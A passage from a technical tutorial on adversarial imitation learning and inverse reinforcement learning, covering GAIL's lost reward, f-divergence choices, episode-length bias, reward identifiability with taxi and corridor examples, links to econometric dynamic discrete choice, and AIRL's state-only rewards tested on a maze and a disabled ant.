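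|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.792 |

The structured classifier's energy is a separate network that can be saved, whereas the ordinary classifier learns only the logit. A new driver trained on the GAIL reward in the table would have no reason to prefer one route over another.

Saving the classifier earlier does not help, because before equilibrium it measures how the policy differs from the expert. Suppose the policy overuses route A, taking routes A, B and C with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The best D is then 0.40 for A, 0.86 for B and 0.67 for C. The GAIL rewards are 0.51, 1.95 and 1.10, so the driver's favourite route, A, gets the lowest reward. These rewards push the current policy in the right direction, but a new policy trained on them would always take route B.

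Generative adversarial imitation learning is derived from IRL, and the derivation pairs the final policy with a cost, but the method loses the reward because of its choice of regulariser together with its weight on entropy. With a constant regulariser and the full entropy term, the paired costs in the example are the maximum-entropy energies, 0, 0.69 and 1.79. In the algorithm, the entropy term has an adjustable weight λ, which Ho and Ermon set to zero on every task except Reacher. With λ at zero, the algorithm's paired cost is the same for every action.

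A positive λ preserves some information about the reward. In the three-route example, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a GAIL reward of λ log q plus a constant. With λ = 0.001, route A earns only 0.0018 more than route C, a difference that is probably too small to notice in a trained network. With λ = 1, the difference would be easy to see, but the policy would no longer imitate the driver. It would take the routes with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25.

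### A hidden cost or a divergence

Finn and colleagues describe a GAN's discriminator as learning a cost function for the generator, but their proof that GANs are equivalent to IRL applies only when the discriminator receives the generator's density. It therefore does not show that every adversarial imitator performs IRL. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that Ho and Ermon bypass the IRL step and do not analyse the learned reward. GAIL as people normally run it is more accurately described as training a policy to minimise a divergence that the classifier estimates.

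That description places GAIL in a large family. An *f-divergence* between two distributions p and q is

D_f(p,q) = Σ_x q(x) f(p(x)/q(x))

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Ho and Ermon's appendix already shows that other classification losses lead to other members of the family. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, and Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, worked out the connection for existing imitation methods. In the table, p and q are the scaled occupancy measures of the expert and the policy, u is p/q, and h is the logit.

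| Divergence | f(u) | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(q‖p) | −log u | h = log D − log(1 − D) |
| Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | −log(1 − D) |
| Forward KL, KL(p‖q) | u log u | −h exp(h) |

Fu and colleagues use the first reward when they classify single steps. Behavioural cloning also minimises a forward KL divergence, but only between action probabilities in the states the expert visited.

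The choice of divergence matters when the policy cannot match the expert exactly, as with the traffic island in the previous section. Suppose drivers pass the island on each side 49.5% of the time and hit it 1% of the time. The learner's steering is imprecise. If it aims between the two paths, it hits the island 50% of the time and passes on each side 25% of the time. If it aims left, it passes on the left 75% of the time and hits the island 25% of the time.

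| Policy | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims between the paths | 0.64 | 0.39 | 1.61 |
| Aims left | infinite | 0.51 | 1.12 |

Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon are both lower for the policy that hits the island more often, and only reverse KL is lower for the safer one. Ke and colleagues report this pattern in their experiments, where policies trained with the first two divergences steered between the expert's options, and they recommend reverse KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues instead say that minimizing GAIL's divergence tends to make the policy settle on a single option. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on how precisely the policy acts. If the learner always went exactly where it aimed, the Jensen–Shannon divergence would be lower for aiming left (0.44) than for aiming at the island (1.33).

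Ghasemipour and colleagues also investigated why adversarial methods do better than cloning with few demonstrations. They considered two explanations, the direction of the divergence and the matching of visited states. To separate the two, they built an adversarial method that minimises forward KL, as cloning does, but over states as well as actions. They concluded that matching the states contributes most, which agrees with the earlier account of compounding error.

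The forward-KL reward averages −KL(p‖q) under the policy, as intended, but against the uniform novice it gives the three routes rewards of −1.06, 0.09 and 0.36, with the highest for the route the driver uses least. A reward can therefore have the right average and still push a policy the wrong way, at least at first. *f-GAIL* (2020) learns f from the demonstrations instead of using a divergence chosen by hand, and reports better policies than with fixed choices.

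### Rewards that depend on the length of an episode

In the theory above, every run has the same length. In many tasks a run, or *episode*, ends when a robot falls over or reaches its goal. Programs usually count the reward after that point as zero, so the sign of the reward matters a great deal.

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so additional steps can raise the total but never lower it. The following taxi journey restates an example from Kostrikov and colleagues. The expert drives from one junction to a second and then to the airport. A looping policy drives to the second junction, returns to the first, and then repeats the expert's journey. Under the best classifier, the drive from the first junction to the second earns a reward of 0.69, the drive to the airport earns 1.10, and the return to the first junction earns zero. With γ = 0.99, the expert's journey earns 1.78 and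 the looping journey earns 2.44, so reinforcement learning favours the loop.

The alternative reward log D is never positive, so it encourages the agent to end episodes early. If the classifier gives an untrained agent's steps a D of 0.1, each step earns a reward of about −2.3, and the agent can avoid further losses soonest by falling over, which ends the episode. The logit of D can take either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training, when the classifier can easily tell the agent's steps from the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents trained with this reward also tended to end episodes early.

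The effect of this bias can be mistaken for successful imitation. On Hopper, where an episode ends if the one-legged robot falls, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with a constant output of 0.5. Every step then earned a reward of 0.69, whatever the expert had done. The agent still scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved.

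The bias does harm when the task is to finish quickly. GAIL's reward failed completely in a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a block, even with 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by adding an *absorbing state* that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The classifier trains on this state too, so it can learn a reward for having finished. A policy that falls early spends more time there than the expert, which lowers D and the reward. Once the policy matches the expert, each step earns the same reward before and after the episode ends, so episode length no longer affects the total.

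The same paper's method, discriminator-actor-critic, reduced the amount of interaction with the environment by an average factor of ten. It keeps all past experience and trains both the policy and the classifier on it. The classifier therefore compares the expert with a mixture of all earlier policies. In principle one should reweight the old samples, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that the method worked well without this.

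### What makes the method work in practice

Implementing GAIL involves dozens of further decisions, and most papers vary only a few of them. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with randomly chosen settings for over 50 decisions. They used eight environments, five with walking or running robots and three with a five-fingered robot hand, and gave the agents 11 demonstrations each. For two of the hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, they had both human and artificial demonstrations.

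Their results confirm the bias from episode length. In tasks where better behaviour means longer episodes, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards when there was no absorbing state, but this advantage disappeared once they added one. With the absorbing state, the logit worked best on demonstrations from artificial experts. The forward-KL reward did much worse than the others, which they attribute to its exponential term.

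Orsini and colleagues found that subtracting log π(a|s) from the classifier's logit, as a structured discriminator does, significantly hurt performance, mainly because it interacted poorly with an algorithm that trains on old experience, where the samples no longer come from the current policy. They measured imitation rather than the quality of the learned reward, and they note that the subtraction serves a different purpose. Someone who only wants a policy still has a reason to leave out both the subtraction and the separate energy.

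Rescaling the observations often changed the score more than changing the reward or the reinforcement-learning algorithm did. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, often worked as well as methods designed for adversarial training. Starting from a cloned policy barely helped, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up learning considerably. The cloned policy usually got worse immediately because the classifier that supplied its reward was still untrained.

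Human demonstrations changed several conclusions. GAIL's original reward worked best on them, smaller classifiers did better, and regularisation mattered more. On the door task, even hiding the expert's actions from the classifier helped. A likely reason is that the humans chose when to stop, while the agent always had to continue for 200 steps, so no policy could match the recordings exactly. Unlike reverse KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence limits the penalty for such a mismatch. Two tasks are too few to support general claims about human data, but they are enough to cast doubt on methods tested only on artificial experts.

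### Differences that have nothing to do with the task

The classifier needs to be small and heavily regularised because it can reduce its loss by using any difference between the two sets. If the driver's GPS recordings round positions to the nearest five metres and the simulator does not, the classifier can identify the simulator's journeys almost perfectly from the decimals. D is then close to zero for all of them, and so is the GAIL reward, whichever route the policy takes. Human hesitations, camera noise and the exact size of a motor command can have the same effect.

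Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, may have met this problem with a seven-billion-parameter robot policy. In an early run, their classifier took the robot's state and action as input and reached 99.8% accuracy within a few steps, possibly because the action features made classification too easy. The policy succeeded on 25.4% of trials, compared with 26.2% before training. When they trained the classifier less, its accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%, but the policy's success rate stayed at about 26%.

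These runs do not isolate the cause, because the policy's learning rate was also low. With a higher learning rate and a classifier given only the robot's joint positions, the success rate rose to 68.8%. The experiments show that a classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of progress, because high accuracy can mean either that the policy still behaves badly or that the classifier relies on an irrelevant feature.

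### Use in robotics in 2026

Zhu and Wang use the method when a good robot policy, the teacher, is available only through an interface that returns actions. The usual way to train a student on its own attempts requires the teacher's probability for each action the student takes, which such an interface may not provide. They instead recorded 1,280 teacher runs once, trained a classifier to distinguish them from the student's runs, and used the classifier's logit as the reward. The student, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, was trained to put objects on a plate in simulation.

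| Policy | Success at some point | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 26.2% | 20.3% |
| Student trained with the classifier | 76.6% | 58.6% |
| Student trained with the teacher's action probabilities | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Teacher | 93.8% | 77.3% |

Training with the classifier worked nearly as well as training with the missing probabilities, but it needed five times as many student runs and 12.5 times as many passes over batches of data. The figures come from 256 trials per policy on one task, and Zhu and Wang did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

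Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, change the classifier. They train a flow-matching model, a generator that learns to turn noise into data, on state-action pairs from both the expert and the policy, with a setting for each source. Under each setting, the model's prediction error is small for pairs that resemble that source's data. The logit is the error under the policy setting minus the error under the expert setting, divided by 0.1. If the errors are 0.45 and 0.30, the logit is 1.5 and D is 0.82.

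The same model also predicts an expert-like action in every state the policy visits, and the policy learns to copy it, much as in behavioural cloning. This second signal helps because the classifier's reward can be wrong far from the demonstrations. On six navigation, manipulation and locomotion benchmarks, the method did better than strong baselines, and using both signals worked better than using either alone.

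Practice on a real robot is slow and can damage it, so other work moves most of the practice into a learned simulator. In *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy trains on runs generated by this simulator. Its reward is the classifier's output minus a penalty where the simulator's predictions are uncertain. This penalty makes the policy cautious, and it collects little data about situations just outside the expert's usual behavior. A second policy takes over for 150 of the 500 steps in each real episode and seeks out states where the predictions are uncertain but from which the main policy could still recover. Chen and colleagues report better imitation across eight simulated environments for the same amount of practice outside the learned simulator.

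All three methods use the classifier to train the policy, then deploy only the policy. The reason is clearest in Zhu and Wang's classifier, whose input is eight joint positions, with no information about the object or the plate. It can guide a student towards the teacher's movements, but it could not be used to judge whether another robot had completed the task.

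## Which rewards fit the same demonstrations

GAIL leaves no reward behind, whereas a structured discriminator contains a cost. Suppose its training goes perfectly, with unlimited demonstrations and the best possible classifier. The cost of each trajectory is then

c(τ) = −log p(τ) − log Z

If outcomes are random, the product of the expert's action probabilities replaces p(τ). The learned costs of 0, 0.69 and 1.79 for the three routes contain the same information as the frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These costs describe what the driver wants only if the maximum-entropy model of the driver is right. Dividing a trajectory's cost among its steps requires further assumptions, because many sets of step costs produce the same behaviour.

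### One free number for every state

Suppose the expert maximises discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its actions. In the maximum-entropy models of the earlier sections, λ was 1. For any λ, the policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ 𝔼[V(s′)]

Taking the logarithm and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ 𝔼[V(s′)]

Enough recordings would reveal the policy and the transition probabilities, but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that every choice of V gives a reward that explains the expert perfectly. If we pick any number V(s) for each state and compute r from the formula, then Q(s,a) equals λ log π(a|s) + V(s). Since the action probabilities in each state add to one, λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ) equals V(s), as the soft Bellman recursion requires. The recursion has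 only one solution when γ < 1, so the chosen numbers are the soft values for r and π is the matching policy.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the last probability in each state follows from the others. That leaves n free numbers in the reward, one for each state.

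### Two rewards for one taxi driver

A driver is always at either the station or the airport, and can wait or drive to the other place. The driver leaves the station with probability 0.8 and the airport with probability 0.5. The table gives two rewards that fit this behaviour, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The myopic reward has V = 0 in both places, and the return-fare reward has V = 0 at the station and V = 10 at the airport.

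| Action | Probability | Myopic reward | Return-fare reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the station | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Drive to the airport | 0.8 | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| Wait at the airport | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Drive to the station | 0.5 | −0.69 | 9.31 |

Under the myopic reward, the driver prefers driving to the airport over waiting at the station. Under the return-fare reward, the driver dislikes the trip to the airport, perhaps because the taxi is empty, but makes it to get a lucrative fare back. We cannot tell the two explanations apart from the driver's choices, however many we record.

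The myopic reward is log π, the expert's soft advantage. Cao and colleagues showed that a version of guided cost learning recovers this reward, up to a constant at each time step, when it includes the transition probabilities and lets rewards vary with time. This reward already accounts for the future consequences of each action in the original environment.

### Potential shaping

The return-fare reward is the myopic reward plus a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with a potential Φ of 0 at the station and −10 at the airport. Over a run of T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. In a run that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. Shaping then adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every run from the same start, so it cannot change which policy is best.

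Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this holds in every environment. They also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number can lead to a best policy that is not the best under the original reward. For example, if a taxi gets a bonus for every drive towards the airport and no matching penalty for driving away, it could go back and forth to collect the bonus.

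The theorem applies to a reward that depends on the next state as well as on the current state and action. If we store the reward by state and action alone, the shaping term is based on where each action used to lead. Suppose a diversion sends every taxi that leaves the station back to it. Both actions at the station now lead to the same place, so only their immediate rewards matter. Using the myopic reward, we predict that the driver will still set off 80% of the time, but using the return-fare reward, we predict 0.05%. If we had stored the return-fare reward by destination as well, a drive that ended back at the station would have earned −0.22, and the two predictions would agree.

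Removing an action does not cause this problem. If the road back from the airport closes and drivers there can only wait, both rewards predict that a driver at the station will leave 64% of the time.

A reward can also rank the actions in every state correctly and still be wrong. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* that an energy learned from the expert's choices in each state can contain an arbitrary offset for that state. This offset is generally not a shaping term. Adding 5 to both actions at the airport leaves their order unchanged, but a driver who plans ahead would wait there 98% of the time instead of 50%, because being at the airport has become valuable.

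### Constants, scale and missing evidence

Adding a constant to the reward of every step is the special case of the formula in which V rises by the same amount in every state. This is harmless if runs never end, but if they can end, a positive constant creates the same bias towards long runs as GAIL's reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires a shaping potential to be zero wherever a run ends.

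The scale of the reward depends on the assumed λ. With λ = 2, the rewards for routes A, B and C would be 0, −1.39 and −3.58 instead of 0, −0.69 and −1.79. A driver with strong preferences and very random choices can produce the same demonstrations as one with weaker preferences and more consistent choices. Ratios do not depend on λ, so we can infer that C is about 2.6 times as far below A as B is. We cannot conclude that one driver cares more about tolls than another unless we know how random each driver's choices are.

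When outcomes are random, the reward may also depend on which outcome occurs. If the expert cannot foresee the outcome, as at the level crossing, their choices reveal only the average reward. Skalse and colleagues call any change to the reward that preserves this average an *S′-redistribution*. They proved that the policy of a maximum-causal-entropy expert determines the reward up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping.

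Trajectories, unlike complete policies, also leave the rewards of unreachable transitions undetermined. With finite data, the rewards of trajectories that neither the expert nor the learner's policy produces are undetermined too, such as the unexplored route through the pedestrian zone.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the expert is noisy. If the expert always acts optimally, Ng and Russell's reward of zero fits any behaviour, so *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) aims to recover the whole set of rewards that fit. The frequency of a noisy expert's mistakes shows how much worse each action is, so a zero reward fits only if the expert chooses completely at random.

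### Evidence that narrows the choice

A second expert can resolve most of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues considered two experts with the same reward but different discount rates or transition probabilities. Each expert's policy gives one formula for the reward, with its own unknown V. Equating the two formulas gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. If the environments differ enough, either the reward is unique up to an additive constant or no reward fits both experts. If none fits, one of the assumptions must be false. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also discusses a degree of freedom that no number of observed policies can remove.

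*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets the condition on the environments in terms of reward shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward. For instance, if actions don't affect the next state, observing a more patient expert gives no more information about the reward, because the future never affects any expert's choice.

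In the two-place example, the diversion would be different enough. So would a driver who cares only about the next step (γ = 0), who would set off for the airport 80% of the time under the myopic reward and 0.05% under the return-fare reward. A driver with a discount rate of 0.89 instead of 0.9 would also be enough in principle, but the figures would be 80% and 79%, and it would take thousands of recorded choices to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that when the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

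They tested the theory on a random problem with ten states and five actions, where they knew the policies and transition probabilities exactly. With a single expert (γ = 0.95), the fitted reward reproduced the policy almost perfectly but was far from the true reward. Adding a second expert (γ = 0.25) let them consistently recover the true reward up to a constant, with remaining errors about ten times smaller. The test confirms the mathematics, but real experts rarely have identical rewards and known discount rates.

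Knowing when a run ends can serve the same purpose as the second expert. In the driver's last move before the end of a shift, only the immediate reward matters, so the myopic and return-fare rewards again predict 80% and 0.05%. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) analysed this case for deterministic environments. The demonstrations then determine the total reward of each trajectory, up to a constant shared by all trajectories from the same start. Whether they also determine the reward of each step depends on which loops are possible in the environment.

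Suppose the driver must always alternate between the two places without waiting, with a choice of roads each way. Adding 1 to every drive from the station and subtracting 1/γ from every drive from the airport changes the total of every run from the same start by the same amount, so no behaviour can reveal the change. If the driver can wait somewhere, runs of the same length can contain different numbers of drives, and behaviour can reveal the change. Kim and colleagues proved that, when each state-action pair can eventually lead to every other, the step rewards are identifiable for long enough runs if and only if no number greater than one divides the length of every loop. They suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences should include a place in the maze where the mouse can stay still.

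Even the first part of this result can fail when outcomes are random. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action leads to a uniformly random state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. No action makes that state more likely, so the expert acts at random, just as it would if all states had equal rewards. Cao and colleagues extended the step-level result to random outcomes, provided the actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways.

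One can also require the reward to depend only on the state. A single expert can then be enough to determine it up to a constant, and Fu and colleagues' method for removing shaping relies on this restriction. However, such a reward may not exist. If the driver's reward depended only on the state, the 4-to-1 preference for going to the airport would mean that being there is more valuable, and the driver would also prefer to wait there by 4 to 1. But the driver leaves the airport half the time, so no state-only reward fits.

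Comparisons provide information that demonstrations lack. Skalse and colleagues considered a person who repeatedly judges which of two short stretches of behaviour is better, and who makes more mistakes when their rewards are close. If we know how noisy the person's judgements are, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, including the additive constant, because the person can compare a single step with no step. A person who never made mistakes would reveal less, because their answers would give only the order of the stretches and not the size of the differences in reward.

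### The same limits in econometrics

Economists studied this problem before machine-learning researchers did, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. In their model, each action has a reward plus a shock that only the decision-maker sees. The decision-maker always picks the best action, but the choices look random to an observer. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), as in maximum-causal-entropy IRL.

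*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that, with suitable units for the shocks, both models predict the same behaviour for every reward and discount rate. They differ only in how they explain that behaviour. When the driver takes route C, the maximum-entropy model treats the choice as random variation, while the economists' model assumes C was the best route that day for a reason the observer could not see, such as a passenger's request. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that the equivalence extends to the fitting procedure. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, maximum-causal-entropy IRL has the same gradient as an estimator that the economist John Rust developed in the 1980s.

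The shared model also makes it possible to learn rewards faster. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 how to compute differences in value between actions directly from observed choice frequencies. Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, used this to avoid solving the whole decision problem after every change to the reward. Their method was up to five times as fast as maximum-entropy IRL with no loss in reward quality, provided there were enough demonstrations to estimate the frequencies.

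Kang attributes the classical identification result to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar, which appeared nearly two decades before Cao and colleagues' theorem. To identify the rewards, economists usually assume a value for the reward of one *anchor action* in every state. Rust's model of engine replacement, for example, sets the reward of one action to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) generalises this assumption to any known average of the rewards in each state. The next table applies two such assumptions to the taxi driver.

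| Action | Waiting earns zero | Rewards in each place average zero |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the station | 0 | −0.79 |
| Drive to the airport | 9.63 | 0.79 |
| Wait at the airport | 0 | 0.10 |
| Drive to the station | −8.25 | −0.10 |

Both columns fit the same choices. If the return-fare reward is the true one, assuming that waiting earns zero reverses the conclusion about which trip is lucrative. That assumption is wrong by only 1.61 at the station and 0.31 at the airport, but V accumulates each error over all future steps, which multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ), here ten. How far an anchor can be trusted therefore depends on the outside evidence for it.

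Recent machine learning papers take the same approach. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a similar normalisation to select one reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a least-squares solution and studies how errors in the estimated policy affect it. These rules make the estimation problem well defined, but the reward they select may not be the expert's.

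Economists care about the difference because they want to predict responses to new policies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of car ownership in Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been high and varied little, so the effect of lower taxes could not be predicted from past behaviour alone. The researchers estimated consumers' preferences, simulated alternatives, and concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher petrol tax could make most citizens better off while raising revenue and reducing emissions. Conclusions about welfare depend on the estimated preferences, so the assumptions that select one reward matter more here than they do for imitating behaviour.

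### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Ambiguity in the reward does no harm if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues apply this test to many kinds of data and many uses. The table summarises the consequences for computing a good policy.

| Change to the reward | In the original environment | In a changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant to every step | Harmless if runs never end | Harmless if runs never end |
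| Multiplying by a positive number | Same best actions | Same best actions |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmless if the reward depends on the next state |
| Redistribution over next states | Harmless | Harmful if outcome probabilities change |
| Changing unreachable transitions | Harmless | Harmful if they become reachable |

Shaping does not affect route planning, because it changes the total reward of every route between the same two places by the same amount. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, a model of travellers' preferences with 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. The model does not need to find the true reward of each road to recommend routes on an existing road network.

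A change in outcome probabilities is much more serious. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if the reward may depend on the next state, the original data place no limit on an action's expected reward in the new environment wherever that action's outcome probabilities have changed. Suppose the barrier at the level crossing is down half the time. Costs of 0 when it is up and 10 when it is down average 5, as do costs of 5 and 5, or −100 and 110. If the barrier is later down only 10% of the time, the expected cost of the shortcut becomes 1, 5 or −79, respectively. Storing rewards by state and action rules out this redistribution but brings back the problem with the diversion.

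## Recovering a reward that works in a changed environment

A learned reward can explain every demonstration and still fail when an action leads somewhere new, as with the diversion at the station. Fu and colleagues developed *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), a classifier method for finding a reward that still works after such changes. To test it, they freeze the learned reward, discard the policy trained with it, and train a new policy on the frozen reward in a changed environment. Most IRL papers test only in the original environment, which Fu, Luo and Levine compare on their project page to "testing on your training set".

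### Classifying single steps

AIRL starts from the structured discriminator for whole trajectories, but policies trained with that discriminator imitated badly in practice. The logit of a trajectory is a sum with one term per step, so its variance grows with the number of steps. If the terms are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum over 100 steps has a standard deviation of 5. The discriminator's output D is 0.62 for a logit of 0.5 and 0.993 for a logit of 5.

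AIRL classifies single steps, as GAIL does, but keeps the policy's action probability in the formula:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

The classifier's logit is f(s,a) − log π(a|s), where f is learned in training, and this logit is used as the policy's reward at each step. Over a run, these rewards add up to the total of f plus an entropy bonus, so training the policy is the usual entropy-regularised problem with f as the reward.

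Once the policy matches the expert, the best D is one half everywhere. This requires exp(f) to equal the expert's action probability π_E(a|s), so

f*(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

which is the expert's soft advantage. There is no separate Z to learn, because at the optimum exp(f) already adds to one over the actions in each state.

Earlier in training, the best f is log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)), where d_E(s) and d_π(s) are how often the expert and the policy visit state s. The second term appears because the classifier also responds to differences in these frequencies. It makes the best f change as the policy improves, unlike the best cost in the trajectory classifier. Fu and colleagues' proof that AIRL performs maximum-causal-entropy IRL therefore assumes a policy that is optimal for the current f.

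### A corridor with swapped buttons

The soft advantage is a poor reward to use in a changed environment, because its value for each action depends on where that action led in the original environment. Suppose a robot moves between the two ends of a short corridor. Each button, left or right, moves the robot to that end, or keeps it there if it is already there. A charger at the right end gives a reward of 2 for every step that begins there.

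Being at the right end is then worth 2 more than being at the left. With γ = 0.9, the right button's Q is higher by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an expert with λ = 1 presses right on 86% of steps. The soft advantages are log 0.858 = −0.15 for the right button and log 0.142 = −1.95 for the left, wherever the robot is.

Now suppose an electrician swaps the wires, so the right button sends the robot to the left end. A new policy trained with the soft advantages as its reward still presses right 86% of the time, because that reward depends only on the button. The robot spends 86% of its steps away from the charger and earns 0.28 per step. Pressing buttons at random would earn 1.00, and a policy retrained on the true reward would earn 1.72. This example simplifies one from a proof by Fu and colleagues.

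### Separating the reward from the shaping

Their remedy is to split f into two learned functions:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward to keep, and it depends only on the state. The other terms have the form of potential shaping, and one discards h after training. The split works because the soft advantage has the same structure. When every action has a certain outcome,

f*(s,a,s′) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

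so g can equal the true reward r, and h can equal the soft value V. In the corridor, V is 19.53 at the left end and 21.53 at the right end.

| Robot's position | Button | g(s) | γh(s′) − h(s) | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | Left | 0 | −1.95 | −1.95 |
| Left end | Right | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Right end | Left | 2 | −3.95 | −1.95 |
| Right end | Right | 2 | −2.15 | −0.15 |

The last column contains the same soft advantages as before, so the classifier performs just as well, but g now holds the reward for being at the charger. After the swap, a policy trained on g presses the left button 86% of the time and earns 1.72 per step.

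Fu and colleagues proved that when f is optimal, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the soft value plus a constant. The proof requires a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics and a property called decomposability.

If g could depend on the action, it could equal the soft advantage, with h zero everywhere, and the corridor problem would return. A state-only g avoids this but fails if the true reward depends on the action. Suppose pressing the right button carries a penalty of 0.9, so the expert presses it on only 71% of steps. AIRL can fit this behavior perfectly with a g that makes the right end worth 1 instead of 2, because in the original corridor a penalty for pressing the button is equivalent to a penalty for arriving at the right end. After the swap, the route to the charger no longer incurs the penalty. The expert would take it 94% of the time, but a policy trained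 on g takes it only 71%.

Determinism matters because f depends on the next state that occurred, while the soft advantage averages over all possible next states. If each button sometimes sends the robot to the wrong end, pressing right can lead to either end. The best value of f for that press is the same whichever end the robot reaches, so h must be equal at the two ends. But then f is the same for both buttons and cannot express the expert's preference. Fu and colleagues describe f in stochastic environments as a one-sample estimate of the advantage, and their recovery theorem does not cover these environments.

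Decomposability requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition fails for the previous section's taxi driver, who must always alternate between the station and the airport, because each place leads only to the other. As a result, g can rise at one place and fall at the other without changing the fit. If waiting later becomes possible, an agent trained on such a g could stay at the airport, even if the two places are equally good.

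Fu and colleagues also state a converse that is too strong, that a reward giving the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping term depends on the next state, yet adding it to g would not change the best policy under any dynamics. The counterexample in Fu and colleagues' proof is a reward assigned by action, and their conclusion does hold for such rewards.

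### The maze and the ant

The first test used small random problems with 16 states and four actions, where one state had a reward of 1. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new transition probabilities. When the reward depended on both state and action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and a policy trained on it was only marginally better than a random one.

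Two larger tests used simulated control. In one, a point in a maze has to reach a goal by going left around a wall during training and right around it during testing. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learns to run, and the researchers then shrink and disable its two front legs. The table gives the average true rewards that Fu and colleagues reported over five runs.

| Method | Learned reward depends on | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
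|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory classifier | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Trajectory classifier | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy moved unchanged | No reward | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the ant, it led to only 41% of the true reward's score, but every other method failed to move the ant forward. The retrained ant turned around and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

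The comparison between the two versions of AIRL is the most informative, since they differ in how they restrict the reward. GAIL's policy was transferred without retraining, so its score shows the weakness of transferring a policy and does not test GAIL's reward. The trajectory classifier did not learn the original tasks well, so its scores are little evidence of whether its reward could transfer.

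On standard imitation tasks, where nothing changes between training and testing, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well with 50 demonstrations:

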